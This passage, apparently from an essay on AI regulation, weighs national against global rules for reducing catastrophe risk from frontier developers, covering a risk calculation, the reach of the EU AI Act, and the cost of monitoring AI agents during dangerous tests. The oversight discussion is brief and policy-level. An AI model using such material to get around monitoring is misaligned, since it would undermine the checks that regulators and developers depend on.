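In the earlier illustration, five developers each had an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, which made the total risk 9.6%. Suppose three of them are American and two are Chinese. If an American law halves the risk from the first three, the total falls to 6.8%, compared with 4.9% if all five halve their risks. The national law therefore achieves about three fifths of the reduction that a global rule would. This estimate holds for accidents but much less for misuse, since attackers could switch to a Chinese model.

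National rules can also reach foreign companies. A Chinese company that wants European customers, for example, has to comply with the EU's AI Act. Lifland and colleagues think it may be better to start with domestic rules, partly because American rules could create inspection methods that China might later accept. A country that already inspects its own developers can offer to let a rival see the results.

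Bessent's objection is therefore stronger against some national rules than others. Monitoring agents during dangerous tests takes money and computing power, but probably reduces a developer's lead only a little. Longer delays reduce the lead more, so a country could loosen its speed limit if independent tests showed that the lead had fallen below a set number of months. Those tests would have to be better than today's, since current estimates of the lead range from a few months to two years.
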